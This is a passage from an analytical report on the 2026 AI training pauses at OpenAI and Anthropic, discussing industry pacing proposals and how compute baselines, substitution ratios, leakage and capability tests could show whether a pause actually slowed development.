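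Even if the factor of two is exactly right, it does not show that the pause had no effect. METR compared 2026 with an earlier period, whereas the effect of the pause is the difference from a 2026 without one. If the pause had stopped all of Anthropic's progress for six weeks, a much larger effect than it really had, the company would have had 46 productive weeks instead of 52. It would have needed a speed of about 2.26 in those weeks to average 2.0 over the year. Both numbers fall well within METR's range of uncertainty, so its estimate could not detect even a complete six-week stop.

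The effect could also appear after the assessment ended. METR dated many models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees. A model that missed some RL environments in August might have reached employees after October 29, or it might have been trained on those environments in September and caught up. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so they may hardly measure the skills that the paused environments would have taught.

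Other causes were also speeding up progress at the time. In April, before any of these pauses, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. METR estimated that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80 percent of Anthropic's speed-up by October 2026, and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

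Tadepalli thinks METR gives AI too much credit. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles progress, and compute accounts for 45 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. After allowing for the likely growth in research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the credit below half.

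How well a pause works depends on what caused the acceleration, which is disputed. If growth in research compute caused much of it, a pause that reduced research compute would slow progress considerably, while one that only moved chips between experiments would do far less. If AI labour caused most of it, restricting the agents that researchers use might matter more than restricting training runs.

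### The order of the Astra releases

OpenAI's pauses seem to have delayed products by weeks or a few months, judging by the release dates of its Astra models. The dates do not show how much of that time OpenAI later made up. The intervals between releases also cannot be compared with an earlier one, because OpenAI had not released any Astra model before its first pause.

| Model | What happened | Timing relative to the pauses |
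|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Released in early September 2026 | After the first pause and before the second |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved in late September | Withdrawn during the second pause |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released in November 2026 | At least a month after the second pause |

OpenAI wrote on September 1 that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks, and that the model would be available soon. Journalists were reporting heavy use of it by September 11, so GPT-6 Astra came out between those dates. GPT-6.2 Astra followed seven to thirteen weeks later. If GPT-6.1 Astra had appeared in October as planned, customers would have waited at most about eight and a half weeks for a new version.

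The dates of the first release are weak evidence about the longest interruption, because OpenAI was holding back its larger RL runs for future versions of Astra. Their delay would show up in GPT-6.1, GPT-6.2 or a later model. The November release is equally consistent with a delayed run that OpenAI finished soon after restarting it and with a model that did not depend on that run, since OpenAI has not disclosed which run produced which model.

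OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its alignment tests, so part of the gap would probably exist even without the training pause. The new version in November may have included improvements that OpenAI had planned for a later release. In that case, customers missed one version, but the research was delayed only a little. OpenAI's internal schedule from before July 20 would help distinguish these possibilities if it gave each model's expected date and capability.

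## What changes when some companies pause and others do not

If one company pauses and its models arrive two months late, the most advanced AI in the world may be delayed by much less, because a competitor may have been only one month behind. Most proposals for a slowdown therefore ask several companies to act together. The best-known early attempt was in 2023, and no major company paused.

### The 2023 open letter

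In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. More than 1,100 people signed within days, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Kahn, 2023). The Guardian (2023) later reported more than 30,000 signatories.

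Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian six months later that executives had continued their work because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". He and many signatories had not expected a pause, and some signatories mainly hoped to give cautious developers an argument for slowing down.

Even if every laboratory had complied, most development could have continued. The signatories wrote that they did not want to pause AI development in general, and they encouraged laboratories to shift their work to making existing systems more accurate and reliable.

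The six-month pause requested in the letter might have changed little at OpenAI. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but was doing other work on top of GPT-4. In November it released GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version that could read much longer documents. If OpenAI had no larger training run planned for those six months, it could have honoured the letter without cutting any planned work.

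Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now supports a slowdown but still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, so laboratories would have had no good use for the extra time.

### What the 2026 proposals would stop

Most of the prominent proposals of 2026 came from inside the companies. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro described AI taking over a growing share of the work of building AI. Chan and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* that the two wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Clark and Favaro did not ask anyone to stop yet. Companies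 would need a way to verify that their rivals had slowed down, so that none could secretly use the pause to get ahead.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, but the letter itself did not limit any workload. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised them for separating this groundwork from a call to intervene immediately.

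It also left "pacing" undefined. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. Under this definition, companies could still expand work on weaker models, and the controls would not apply to companies elsewhere.

Amodei's essay followed on September 12. He proposed first placing outside evaluators in every frontier company, then setting common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress for companies in democratic countries, and finally reaching agreements with authoritarian governments. He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he did not name any workload that should stop. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz,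 2026).

On September 29, during OpenAI's second pause, six companies signed an accord at the White House. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the accord's measures limits training by itself.

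In June, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should decide the pace of AI. By September, it also supported working with other frontier companies without waiting for governments (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). That month, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down alone before and would do so again (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). In October, he went through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed with OpenAI employees (The Information, *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*).

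A more specific proposal came from Pachocki on November 22. He wants frontier developers to agree on capability limits and not to cross them until researchers can better understand and monitor their models. It is unclear whether this was the pacing blueprint that OpenAI had promised in October. Pachocki would measure capability by how well a model predicts text it has never seen:

log-perplexity = −(average of log *p*)

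Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*). Pachocki writes that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear below a score of 0.8.

A limit on perplexity would mainly restrict pretraining. Unless the agreement also covered reinforcement learning, a company at the limit could use its chips to make existing models much better at programming or research. Companies further behind would find the limit easy to accept because they could keep training until they reached it, while the leader would give up its lead.

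*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines legislation for companies at or near the frontier. A company would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. The legislation would also set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models whose safety had not kept up.

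| Proposal | What it would stop | What could still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of models stronger than GPT-4 | Improvements to existing models, smaller models, customer service |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Nothing until someone used the option to pause | Everything until then |
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing | Everything |
| Amodei's first essay, September | No particular workload | Any work that met the agreed standards and limits |
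| White House accord, September | Nothing by itself | Any work that a company's own controls allow |
| Pachocki, November | Training past a shared perplexity limit | RL, agents and data generation with models within the limit |
| Amodei's waiting period, November | Capability research that uses the newest model | The same research with older models |

### How much a waiting period delays

Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days. Parekh notes that safety and security researchers can use the new model during that time. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that AI by 84 days.

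Even that is too generous, because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait. Researchers would still have the previous model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one, the work done during a wait of *w* days would have taken only *w* ÷ *s* days with the new model. The company is therefore behind by the difference:

delay = *w* × (1 − 1 ÷ *s*)

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
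|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Three times as fast | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

If each generation of models doubled the speed of research, six 14-day waits would delay progress by 42 days. If each generation made research only 1.2 times as fast, the delay would be 14 days. An advantage of waiting periods is that they have the most effect when AI is accelerating its own development fastest, because the delay grows with the usefulness of the new model. They do little to slow ordinary research, and they free no chips, since researchers can run the same experiments with an older assistant.

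Anthropic's other measures may slow it down more. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay. Parekh adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were following, including some of its most senior capability researchers.

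A company that postpones a training run can use the chips for other research, but it is harder to replace the staff it moves to other work. If Anthropic's best pretraining researchers spend the winter on security, the company may keep its chips fully busy and still develop fewer ideas for its next model.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, has been one of the most prominent critics of these proposals. In August he argued that Amodei's ideas for regulation would leave models waiting in long queues for approval. After the September essay, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

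Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, for example by supporting rules that only large companies can afford to follow. It is reasonable to suspect Anthropic of this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A rule that held every company at its current speed would help preserve that lead. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares days before its June post.

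Supporters can answer that the draft legislation covers only companies at or near the frontier, so a small startup would not have to wait in a queue. Fortune (2026) addresses the queues by comparing AI with restaurants. San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them.

A voluntary pause does not fit the charge of regulatory capture well, because a company that slows down alone gives its rivals an advantage, while capture is supposed to hold them back. By November Anthropic had met part of Sacks's challenge by delaying a training run and pausing the general release of new frontier models. But the waiting period it adopted was less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. This is consistent with both a fear of losing ground to competitors and a preference for rules that bind them.

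Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he does not trust the industry to police itself. His objection applies even if every executive is sincere, because a company that sets its own pace can also change it. According to Parekh, Amodei describes Anthropic's new measures as experiments.

Antitrust law can also be an obstacle, because it restricts agreements among competitors. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Altman has said that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both can be right, because a company can delay its own training run without asking anyone, but an agreement among several companies to limit what they build is legally riskier.

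### The concern about China

Sacks also argued that regulation would handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same limits. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by the length of their companies' lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

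A single six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 percent of such a lead. If a 90-day waiting period delayed each new model by 45 days, the delays would total 180 days after four models, nearly all of a six-month lead. This assumes that Chinese developers would keep their previous pace and that every leading US company would be delayed equally.

If American progress slows, Chinese developers might slow down too, because some of their progress depends on American models and they would have less to copy. A developer can train a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, or steal the stronger model. Anthropic spent part of its delay on security, and found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. If that work makes theft harder, the delay could preserve some of the American lead, though it would not slow the progress that Chinese companies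 make on their own.

Amodei also wants tighter export controls on chips, which would limit how quickly Chinese companies could take advantage of an American slowdown. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that there are other ways to restrain China and that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

The other reply is to include China. Fortune (2026), reporting on the July letter, mentioned experts who favour an agreement like those on nuclear arms, with verification and limits on both sides. IFP, a think tank, recommends that the US government use its existing talks with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare verification methods. Including China would help with a long pause, but a company that needs to repair a broken test environment this week cannot wait for a treaty, and a two-week stop is too short to reduce the US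 lead by much.

### How work moves between companies

Even if none of the work moves to China, it could move to a domestic competitor, most directly through rented chips. During a pause of several months, a company may let some leases expire or postpone new ones, and cloud providers can then rent the capacity to others. This would move AI development to another company only if the new customer were a rival developer rather than, for example, a bank running a chatbot.

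Customers can switch to a competitor even if no chips change hands. Suppose a delayed release leads customers to shift $100 million of monthly spending to a competitor, which spends half of it on research compute. At about $8,000 a month for each Blackwell chip, that half would pay for roughly 6,250 more chips. At first, however, the new customers could slow the competitor's research, because it would have to serve them with chips it already has.

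The pauses of 2026 probably led few customers to switch, since both companies kept their services running. Anthropic disrupted customers more in June, when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and those who depended on the models had to find alternatives. Figures on how many returned would be better evidence about switching than anything that happened during the training pauses.

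Staff could leave a company that pauses or be drawn to it. A researcher whose experiments are on hold may move to a laboratory that is still running them, taking valuable knowledge of what works. Others prefer a cautious employer. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to please Anthropic. He also thinks Anthropic speeds up the race by competing at the front, which could outweigh the good example it sets.

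The strongest pressure may come from rivalry itself. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the problem is that no single laboratory can afford to brake alone. A prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better by cooperating. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better:

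| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Company A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

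A short pause is easier than the dilemma implies. When Axios published the article on July 30, OpenAI had probably already been pausing some of its RL for ten days, without any promise from its rivals. A company may slow down alone if an accident would hurt it more than the lost time. In the table, A's payoffs for racing would then be low enough to make slowing down the better choice. The time lost in a six-month pause would hurt the company much more, so a promise from competitors would be more valuable.

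A rival's response is also hard to predict. The rival may work harder because it sees a chance to overtake the leader, as Clark and Favaro fear the "least cautious" developers will. But the companies' releases also put some of the pressure on each other. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, described a "very rapid treadmill of constant leapfrogging" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). If one company releases less often, another may feel able to test its own model for another month.

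Some companies would probably stay outside any voluntary agreement. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has opposed a coordinated slowdown, even though Meta AI's chief scientist signed the July letter.

### What rivals released in autumn 2026

Google DeepMind's releases that autumn might suggest that development moved to a company that did not pause. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after its safety tests. On October 28, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon first overall. Three weeks later, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks.

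Given the timing, the pauses probably did not cause much of this. GPT-4.5 took an estimated 90 to 165 days to train. If Gemini 4 Carbon took that long, Google must have started training it by the end of July, weeks before OpenAI disclosed its first pause, and must have reserved the chips and prepared the data even earlier. Google might have brought a release forward to take advantage of OpenAI's absence, but that would have shifted customers to Google without increasing the amount of research.

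A company's ranking also depends on its competitors. By shelving its own model, OpenAI could have put Google in first place even if Google had changed nothing. Google's lead was also brief. When Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Neon in November, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places.

Work could still have moved between companies. A rival that hired researchers or rented more chips in September because of the pauses might not release the resulting model until 2027.

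### The effect on the industry as a whole

The effect of a partial pause on total research depends on how many companies join, how much of their work they pause and how their rivals respond. Suppose companies with 60 percent of the industry's research compute pause a quarter of their work. If all the freed chips leave research, the industry's total falls by 0.60 × 0.25, or 15 percent. At the substitution ratio of 0.85 that OpenAI's August figures suggest, 85 percent of that reduction is offset, and the total falls by 2.25 percent.

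Growth at other companies reduces the effect further:

industry reduction = *m* × *q* × (1 − *r*) − (1 − *m*) × *g*

Here *m* is the pausing companies' share of research compute, *q* is the share of their work they pause, *r* is the substitution ratio, and *g* is the growth that the pause causes elsewhere. In the table, *m* is 60 percent and *q* is 25 percent throughout.

| Substitution ratio | No growth elsewhere | 5 percent growth | 10 percent growth |
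|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15 percent | −13 percent | −11 percent |
| 0.5 | −7.5 percent | −5.5 percent | −3.5 percent |
| 0.85 | −2.25 percent | −0.25 percent | +1.75 percent |

With a substitution ratio of 0.85, the other companies need to grow by only 5.6 percent to cancel the whole reduction, compared with 37.5 percent if there is no substitution. Growing by 37.5 percent within a few weeks is hardly possible when chips are scarce, so competitors are much less able to offset a pause that actually takes chips out of research.

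Having the original companies cut their ratio from 0.85 to 0.5 would reduce the total more than getting the whole industry to join at 0.85. The first change would increase the reduction from 2.25 percent to 7.5 percent, and the second would increase it to 3.75 percent. Universal membership would also remove the risk of growth elsewhere, which could matter a great deal in a long pause. For a short pause, companies should probably first agree on what to do with the freed chips.

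A real group of companies could have a very different ratio from OpenAI's. Total compute is also an imperfect guide to the frontier. If only the leading company pauses, it can delay the world's most capable model by no more than its lead over its fastest rival. If that lead is three months, a two-month pause could delay the frontier by two months, but a six-month pause could delay it by only three.

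For OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, that limit may have been low. Google's brief first place in October suggests that, among released models, the two companies led by weeks at most. Their unreleased models may have been further ahead, in which case a pause could have delayed the frontier by longer than the public rankings suggest.

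## Which measurements would tell a slowdown from relabelled work

Before their pauses, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published what it would count or how much activity it expected without them. Much of the uncertainty about 2026 comes from this omission, which companies could avoid next time with records they already keep. Eight measures could help show whether a pause slowed development, moved it elsewhere or only relabelled it.

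| Measure | Who holds the figures | How soon an effect shows | What would indicate a reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and end condition, stated in advance | Everyone, once the company announces them | At once | Nothing by itself, but it fixes what the other measures count |
| Total research compute against a baseline | The company | Within days | Use below the baseline while the chips were available |
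| Substitution ratio | The company | Within days, though it can change for weeks | A ratio well below 1 |
| Size and progress of the largest run | The company | Within a day | Less training completed than planned |
| Number and scale of experiments | The company | One to two weeks | Less compute in experiments, especially large ones |
| Research use of the strongest model | The company | At once | A fall that weaker models do not make up for |
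| Capability trend | Outside testers for released models, the company for the rest | Months | Several models in a row below the earlier trend |
| Timing of later releases | Everyone has the dates, but only the company has the original schedule | Months | Delays against a schedule written before the pause |

### Published proposals

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published proposal for measuring activity inside an AI company. It sets out 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and development (R&D). One is how a company divides its compute among pretraining, later training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of models and serving customers. Others are the number of researchers, how they spend their time, and how much compute it takes to reach a fixed test score.

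Chan and colleagues designed these metrics to track automation, not to judge a pause. Judging a pause requires comparing what a company did with what it would have done without a restriction, and none of the metrics allows that comparison.

Only some of the eight measures come from published work. Chan and colleagues list compute distribution and capability tests. OpenAI calculated the offset on which the substitution ratio is based and published a count of experiments. The other measures, including declaring a baseline in advance and comparing the largest training run with its plan, are suggestions based on gaps in the evidence on 2026.

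Researchers' own accounts of whether a pause had slowed them down would be weak evidence, though easier to collect. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey about the usefulness of AI gave the company's conclusions very little support. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. A survey during a pause would have the further problem that staff would know which answer made their employer look good.

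### Scope and end condition

Paused work is harder to relabel if the company defines it by what the chips do. A pause on "RL on models intended for deployment" would not cover the same work on an experimental model. A pause on "any job in which our most capable models attempt tasks and a program scores the attempts" would cover both, even if the company called the job an evaluation.

The condition for ending a pause should be specific enough for outsiders to tell when the company has met it. In August, OpenAI wrote that it would hold its largest run until it had "more evidence of alignment", but it did not name a test or a score. When the run restarted on August 28, outsiders could not tell whether the company had met its condition or relaxed it.

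A fixed date is easy to check but may come before the repairs are finished. A test result is usually better. For example, the company could require that 300 independent attempts to break out of the repaired environment all fail. The true success rate would then probably be below 1 percent, since the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 3 ÷ 300. That figure applies only to attackers like the ones in the test, so a more capable model would need a new test.

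Even a precise statement does not reveal where the freed chips go, so the other measures are still necessary.

### How to set a baseline when compute keeps growing

Total research compute is probably the most useful single measure, because renaming a job within research does not change it. If a company relabels 20 chips' worth of RL as evaluation, RL falls by 20, evaluation rises by 20, and the total stays the same. The total has to include the coding agents that researchers use, even when they run on the same servers as the public product. Otherwise the company could relabel research as customer service, and the total would fall even though the work had not changed.

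The difficulty is knowing what the total would have been. OpenAI's fleet grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, or roughly 12 percent a month. If research would have kept its share of a fleet growing at that rate, a company that merely held its research compute flat would fall below trend:

| Length of the pause | Trend growth by the end | Flat compute at the end | Flat compute on average |
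|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 5 percent | 5 percent below trend | 3 percent below trend |
| One month | 12 percent | 11 percent below trend | 6 percent below trend |
| Three months | 41 percent | 29 percent below trend | 16 percent below trend |

Research compute could even grow by 20 percent during a three-month pause and still end about 15 percent below trend.

However, chips often arrive in large batches. A company may receive none for two months and then open a data centre with 50,000. If the data centre opens in the first week of a pause, research compute may jump even though the largest run has stopped. If it was always due to open a week after the pause, a smooth trend would include chips the company did not yet have, and the company would appear to have cut back when it had not.

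The company's own plan is a better baseline than a trend line. Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI budgeted compute every quarter, and Chan and colleagues note that companies plan pretraining months ahead and reserve hardware for it. Anthropic also has much of the necessary data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR forecasts of a future model's results and figures on training compute in each domain.

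The choice can reverse the finding. Imagine that a company used 1,000 chips for research in the month before a pause and 1,050 during it:

| Baseline | Expected chips | Apparent effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's level | 1,000 | 5 percent increase |
| Growth of 12 percent a month | 1,120 | 6 percent reduction |
| A plan in which a large run was about to end | 980 | 7 percent increase |

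A company that wanted to appear cautious would choose the middle row. The plan is the best guide if managers wrote it before they considered a pause. A plan written afterwards could include large runs that nobody intended to start. The company should also publish how far its actual research compute differed from earlier plans. If the difference is usually up to 8 percent, a 3 percent shortfall during a pause is no evidence of a reduction.

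An outage can also push compute below the baseline. If a power failure shuts down 30 percent of the research chips for two days, that week's compute drops by almost 9 percent. Counting available chip-hours as well as used ones would distinguish an outage from a pause, because an outage lowers both counts while a pause lowers only the hours used.

When OpenAI shut down its container service in July, the chips still had power, but most RL could not run on them. The fall in RL is therefore poor evidence of what a voluntary pause achieves.

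The company should keep counting the compute it uses after the pause ends. If research uses more than planned over the next few weeks, the company is making up the lost compute, and part of the reduction was only a delay.

### Substitution inside a company and leakage outside it

The substitution ratio uses the same figures, divided between the paused work and everything else. That division depends on how jobs are labelled, so the ratio is easier to distort than the total. Suppose paused RL falls by 40 chips while evaluation rises by 30, and 25 of those 30 are running the old RL tasks under a new name. A company that counted only training as "other development" would report a ratio of 0, while one that counted all research would report 0.75. The safest rule is to keep the categories from before the pause and count any new kind of job as other development.

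Chan and colleagues suggest a classifier that could help by tagging each job submitted to a cluster according to what it does. They also warn that companies organise research differently, so categories may not match from one company to another. This matters less for a pause, because the main comparison is between a company's work and its own plan.

Economists use a related measure for climate policy, called the leakage rate. When a country taxes carbon, a cement factory may close there and another may expand abroad. The leakage rate is the rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the fall in the country with the tax. If the tax cuts domestic emissions by 10 million tonnes and raises foreign emissions by 2 million, the leakage rate is 20 percent.

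Leakage crosses a border, whereas the substitution ratio covers movement inside one company. A pause can cause both. If the leakage rate is the rise in research at other companies divided by the net fall at the company that paused, then:

remaining reduction = fall in the paused work × (1 − substitution ratio) × (1 − leakage rate)

If a pause takes 100 chips from the paused work, and the substitution ratio is 0.85 and leakage is 20 percent, the number of chips used for research worldwide falls by 12. With the same leakage but no substitution, it falls by 80.

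Forest protection is a closer parallel to substitution. A buyer of carbon credits may pay a landowner to spare one forest, and the landowner may then cut down another. There is also a baseline problem, because the payment saves nothing if the landowner never planned to cut the first forest. Likewise, a company gives up nothing by pausing a training run it had no plans to start.

The comparison with carbon is imperfect because a chip-hour contributes more to frontier progress at some companies than at others, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. If chips move from the leading developer to one that is a year behind, leakage could reach 100 percent and the pause could still delay the world's most capable model.

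Leakage is also much harder to measure than substitution. A company can see its own chips move from one job to another, but a rival that rents more chips in October has no reason to report whether a pause elsewhere made them available. A fall in chip rents at the start of a pause might suggest leakage, but rents were rising steeply when OpenAI paused in September, which would have hidden a small effect.

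### The largest run and the smaller experiments

The largest run is easy to follow if the company publishes how many arithmetic operations of training it planned to complete by each date and how many it actually completed. A stop would be visible the next day. The gap is easier to interpret when expressed as time. A run that reaches its day-60 target on day 74 is 14 days behind.

The same figures would show how quickly the company catches up. A run that restarts on 20 percent more chips does 1.2 days of planned work each day, so it would need 70 days to make up for a two-week stop. If it has only 30 days left, it will still be eight days of planned work behind at the end of them.

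A company could get around this measure by splitting the run in two or declaring a different run the largest, so it should identify the run before the pause and follow any successor that starts from the same saved model. It should also subtract training it later discards, such as the three days Anthropic threw away in February.

When measuring smaller experiments, the compute they use matters more than how many there are. Suppose a company normally runs 1,000 experiments of eight chip-days each and one of 20,000 chip-days. During a pause, it drops the large one and runs 1,100 small ones. The number of experiments rises by 10 percent, but total compute falls by 69 percent, from 28,000 chip-days to 8,800.

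A useful report would group experiments into a few size bands and give the number of experiments and the compute used in each. The band closest in size to the largest runs deserves most attention, because Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests that extra labour may not be able to replace experiments that large. If experiments in that band continued at the planned rate, the company probably kept learning how its methods work at scale, even while its largest run was on hold.

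Experiment counts will also probably become less informative as agents run more of the experiments. An agent can launch 50 variations of a test overnight, where a person might have chosen three. OpenAI cautions that such figures are easy to gather but hard to interpret.

### Research use of the strongest model

A pause might allow training to continue but restrict who may use the newest model, as Amodei's proposed waiting period would. The company can then use its logs to measure, within a day, how much work the strongest model does for researchers. If use of that model fell and use of the next-best model did not rise to replace it, that would indicate that the pause had reduced development.

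OpenAI already collects most of the data needed to tell a slowdown from relabelled work. It sorts its research agents' tokens into six phases of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the results, using a classification by Epoch AI. If it also sorted them by model, the figures would show whether the work that Astra stopped doing in August went to older models. OpenAI notes that its figures cover most agent use but not all, so an apparent fall in use could also mean that staff had moved to a tool it did not track.

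Dollar figures are a poor substitute for this breakdown. If the strongest model costs twice as much per token as its replacement, restricting it could halve spending while researchers generate as many tokens as before. Model names can also mislead, because a company might train a smaller model on the restricted model's answers and treat the copy as a different model. The restriction should therefore apply to any model above a stated test score.

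A rise in agent use can also be misleading. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a company may need more automation just to keep up its existing pace. During a pause, researchers might run more agents because the agents are weaker and need more attempts.

Chip counts also don't show when people move to different work. Chan and colleagues propose software that would classify the activity on researchers' screens and report the share of time spent on each kind of work. After July 20, it might have shown that OpenAI's researchers spent half their week rebuilding workflows while their chips ran old experiments. The software would miss time spent thinking away from the computer, and employees might reasonably object to it. A weekly count of staff who had moved to repairs would be cruder but less intrusive.

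### Why capability tests miss a two-week pause

If a pause slows development, later models should be less capable than they would have been. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

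probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and now reach up to 27 hours. If all progress stopped for *d* months and nobody caught up afterwards, the horizon would be lower than otherwise by:

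share lost = 1 − 2^(−*d* ÷ 3.6)

| Complete stop | Effect on the horizon | A 27-hour horizon would instead be |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 7 percent lower | 25.2 hours |
| Two weeks | 8.5 percent lower | 24.7 hours |
| 39 days | 22 percent lower | 21.1 hours |
| Three months | 44 percent lower | 15.2 hours |

None of the 2026 pauses stopped everything, so their effects were probably much smaller than these figures. In the week after August 7, for example, the number of chips assigned to OpenAI's RL fell by about 2.3 percent. If progress had slowed by the same proportion that week, the horizon would be only about 0.1 percent lower.

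The uncertainty in METR's time-horizon estimates is far larger than the effect of a short stop. In a January update of its tasks, METR (2026) reported that the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. The uncertainty was greater for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A three-month stop would have reduced the horizon from 12 hours to 6.7, still inside that interval.

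The intervals are wide because METR had few long tasks and often had to estimate how long they take people. In January it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Many tasks are also similar to one another. METR (2026) describes about 230 tasks from about 80 families, so a model that is unusually good at one family can gain several successes at once. METR warned on its page that its older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, suggested in April that METR's time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete. The harder tasks in the November update should narrow the intervals, but they would have to be far narrower to reveal an 8.5 percent difference.

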